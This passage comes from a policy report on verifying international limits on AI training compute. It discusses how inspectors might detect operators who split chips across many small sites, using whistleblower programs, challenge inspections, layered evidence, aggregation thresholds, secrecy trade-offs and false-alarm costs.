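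The method also depends on trustworthy readings. When the suspect owns the machines, inspectors need protected hardware to take the readings, signatures to show that nobody replaced them in transit, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. The study treats these protections as something engineers still have to build.

### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

People who work on an operation may know about links that no instrument can detect. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for many kinds of rules, and MIRI's summary describes whistleblower protections as easy to implement because they need no technical research. Baker and colleagues, however, call their effectiveness unclear.

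One proposed program would let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer had told inspectors, so that they could notice false statements. Employees would also regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for an employer to keep worried staff from talking. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would further encourage employees to come forward.

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. Independence is even more doubtful here than for sites, because an operator can choose people it trusts and monitor them. Fewer people may also know about a violation if AI systems do more of the engineering.

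Splitting a site creates more potential witnesses, because more sites need more technicians, drivers and landlords, but each of them may know about only one set of chips that looks legal on its own. The people who run the combined job know how the sites work together. A reward that grows with the number of linked chips would give them a stronger reason to come forward, but it would also encourage exaggeration, so inspectors would have to confirm each report.

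Inspectors can gain access to a site through a challenge inspection, which another party to the treaty requests. Scher and colleagues take the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they also cite the hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the 1991 START nuclear treaty. Their draft requires states to give inspectors timely access to records and transport hubs as well as buildings, which matters when inspectors need to trace where a set of chips came from.

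Inside a building, inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. This is strong evidence that the chips exist and fairly good evidence of who holds them. It is weaker evidence that the chips were used together, because joint work may have stopped before the visit. A treaty could therefore require owners to keep logs of jobs and network connections for a fixed period, and treat missing logs as a breach.

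Inspectors also need a reason to choose one building over another, so Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to other methods. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Smaller countries that joined an AI treaty might have to rely on American or Chinese intelligence. The United States and China would each have an interest in collecting intelligence about the other.

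### Combining the evidence

Because each kind of evidence has gaps, the main proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers": security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, external sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could check compliance by itself if fully developed. The first three are mostly technical projects that still need research, while governments already have experience with the other three.

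| Proposal | Do the parts exist? | Who holds them? | Do they belong together? | Main weakness for small sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Satellites, power data, sales records, intelligence | Register of chip clusters, approval of transfers | Monitoring at declared sites, whistleblowers, challenge inspections | The register leaves them out |
| Baker and colleagues | Chain-of-custody checks, whistleblowers, intelligence | Declarations of ownership | Declared jobs, network records, interviews | The methods are meant for thousands of chips |
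| Scher and Thiergart | Chip tracking and inspections | Counts and cameras, later location verification | Records of chip use, limits on connections between sites | Most of the methods need years of research |

Layers of verification add protection only if they cover the same gap. Baker and colleagues divide verification into separate claims, including that operators have declared all their large clusters and that they have declared all the work on those clusters. A violator will look for the claim that inspectors check least well, so ten ways of monitoring declared data centers don't help if nobody is looking for undeclared ones.

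A violator could also split a violation between two rules. Suppose inspectors look only for violations involving at least 10,000 chips. An operator could use 6,000 undeclared chips and hide the use of another 6,000 inside declared data centers. Each part would fall below the threshold, but the total would be 12,000. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall threshold. In this example, each check would have a threshold of 5,000 chips, low enough to cover both parts. This aggregates violations without requiring proof that they are linked, but inspectors have to look for smaller violations, which are harder to detect.

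Evidence will often be suggestive but inconclusive, so Baker and colleagues propose gradual responses, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. Inspectors could then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause at the site before anyone imposed penalties. This approach suits splitting cases well because the first site inspectors find will rarely be enough to show that the combined total exceeds the threshold.

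### Secrecy and the cost of lower thresholds

Some parts of an aggregation case require more sensitive information than others. Ownership records and locations are less valuable to a competitor than model weights or training code. A list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues observe that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

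Proving that chips are working together requires more intrusion, because inspectors must learn what the chips are doing. Telemetry doesn't reveal the content of the work, but a rival could still use it to learn when a company is training a model. Baker and colleagues propose analysing sensitive declarations on computers that both sides have secured, and releasing little more than a finding of compliance or violation. This may make it hard for inspectors to investigate something unexpected, because each follow-up question releases a little more information. Baker and colleagues also warn that careless verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it.

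Hardware costs depend on how precise the inspectors need to be. Giving every data center chip its own sensor or network device would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Replacing chips whose security features prove inadequate would cost far more, about $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each.

Baker and colleagues intend their methods only for cases where thousands of chips are used over several months. They accept some error, which is reasonable at that scale but not for a threshold of sixteen chips. If inspectors could account for 99% of the use of a data center with 100,000 H100s, the missing 1% would equal the work of 1,000 chips, or more than 60 sets of sixteen chips, the MIRI limit.

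A lower threshold would also cover many lawful owners. The 10,000 chips that fill one site can instead fill 625 sites of sixteen, each with its own owner, address and explanation for having the chips. Baker and colleagues warn that checking small-scale use could intrude on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware. Many of the owners would have no compliance staff, and a hospital or a bank might not be allowed to show inspectors its data.

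The number of false alarms also grows with the number of owners. If inspectors took one reading from each of 10,000 small sites where nobody was training a model, a test with the telemetry study's error rate would flag about 300 of them. Inspectors could telephone 300 owners but couldn't search 300 buildings after every round of readings. A less demanding approach would be to require only registration from small holders and save telemetry and visits for sites that other evidence, such as an unexplained sale or a whistleblower's report, had already linked to each other.
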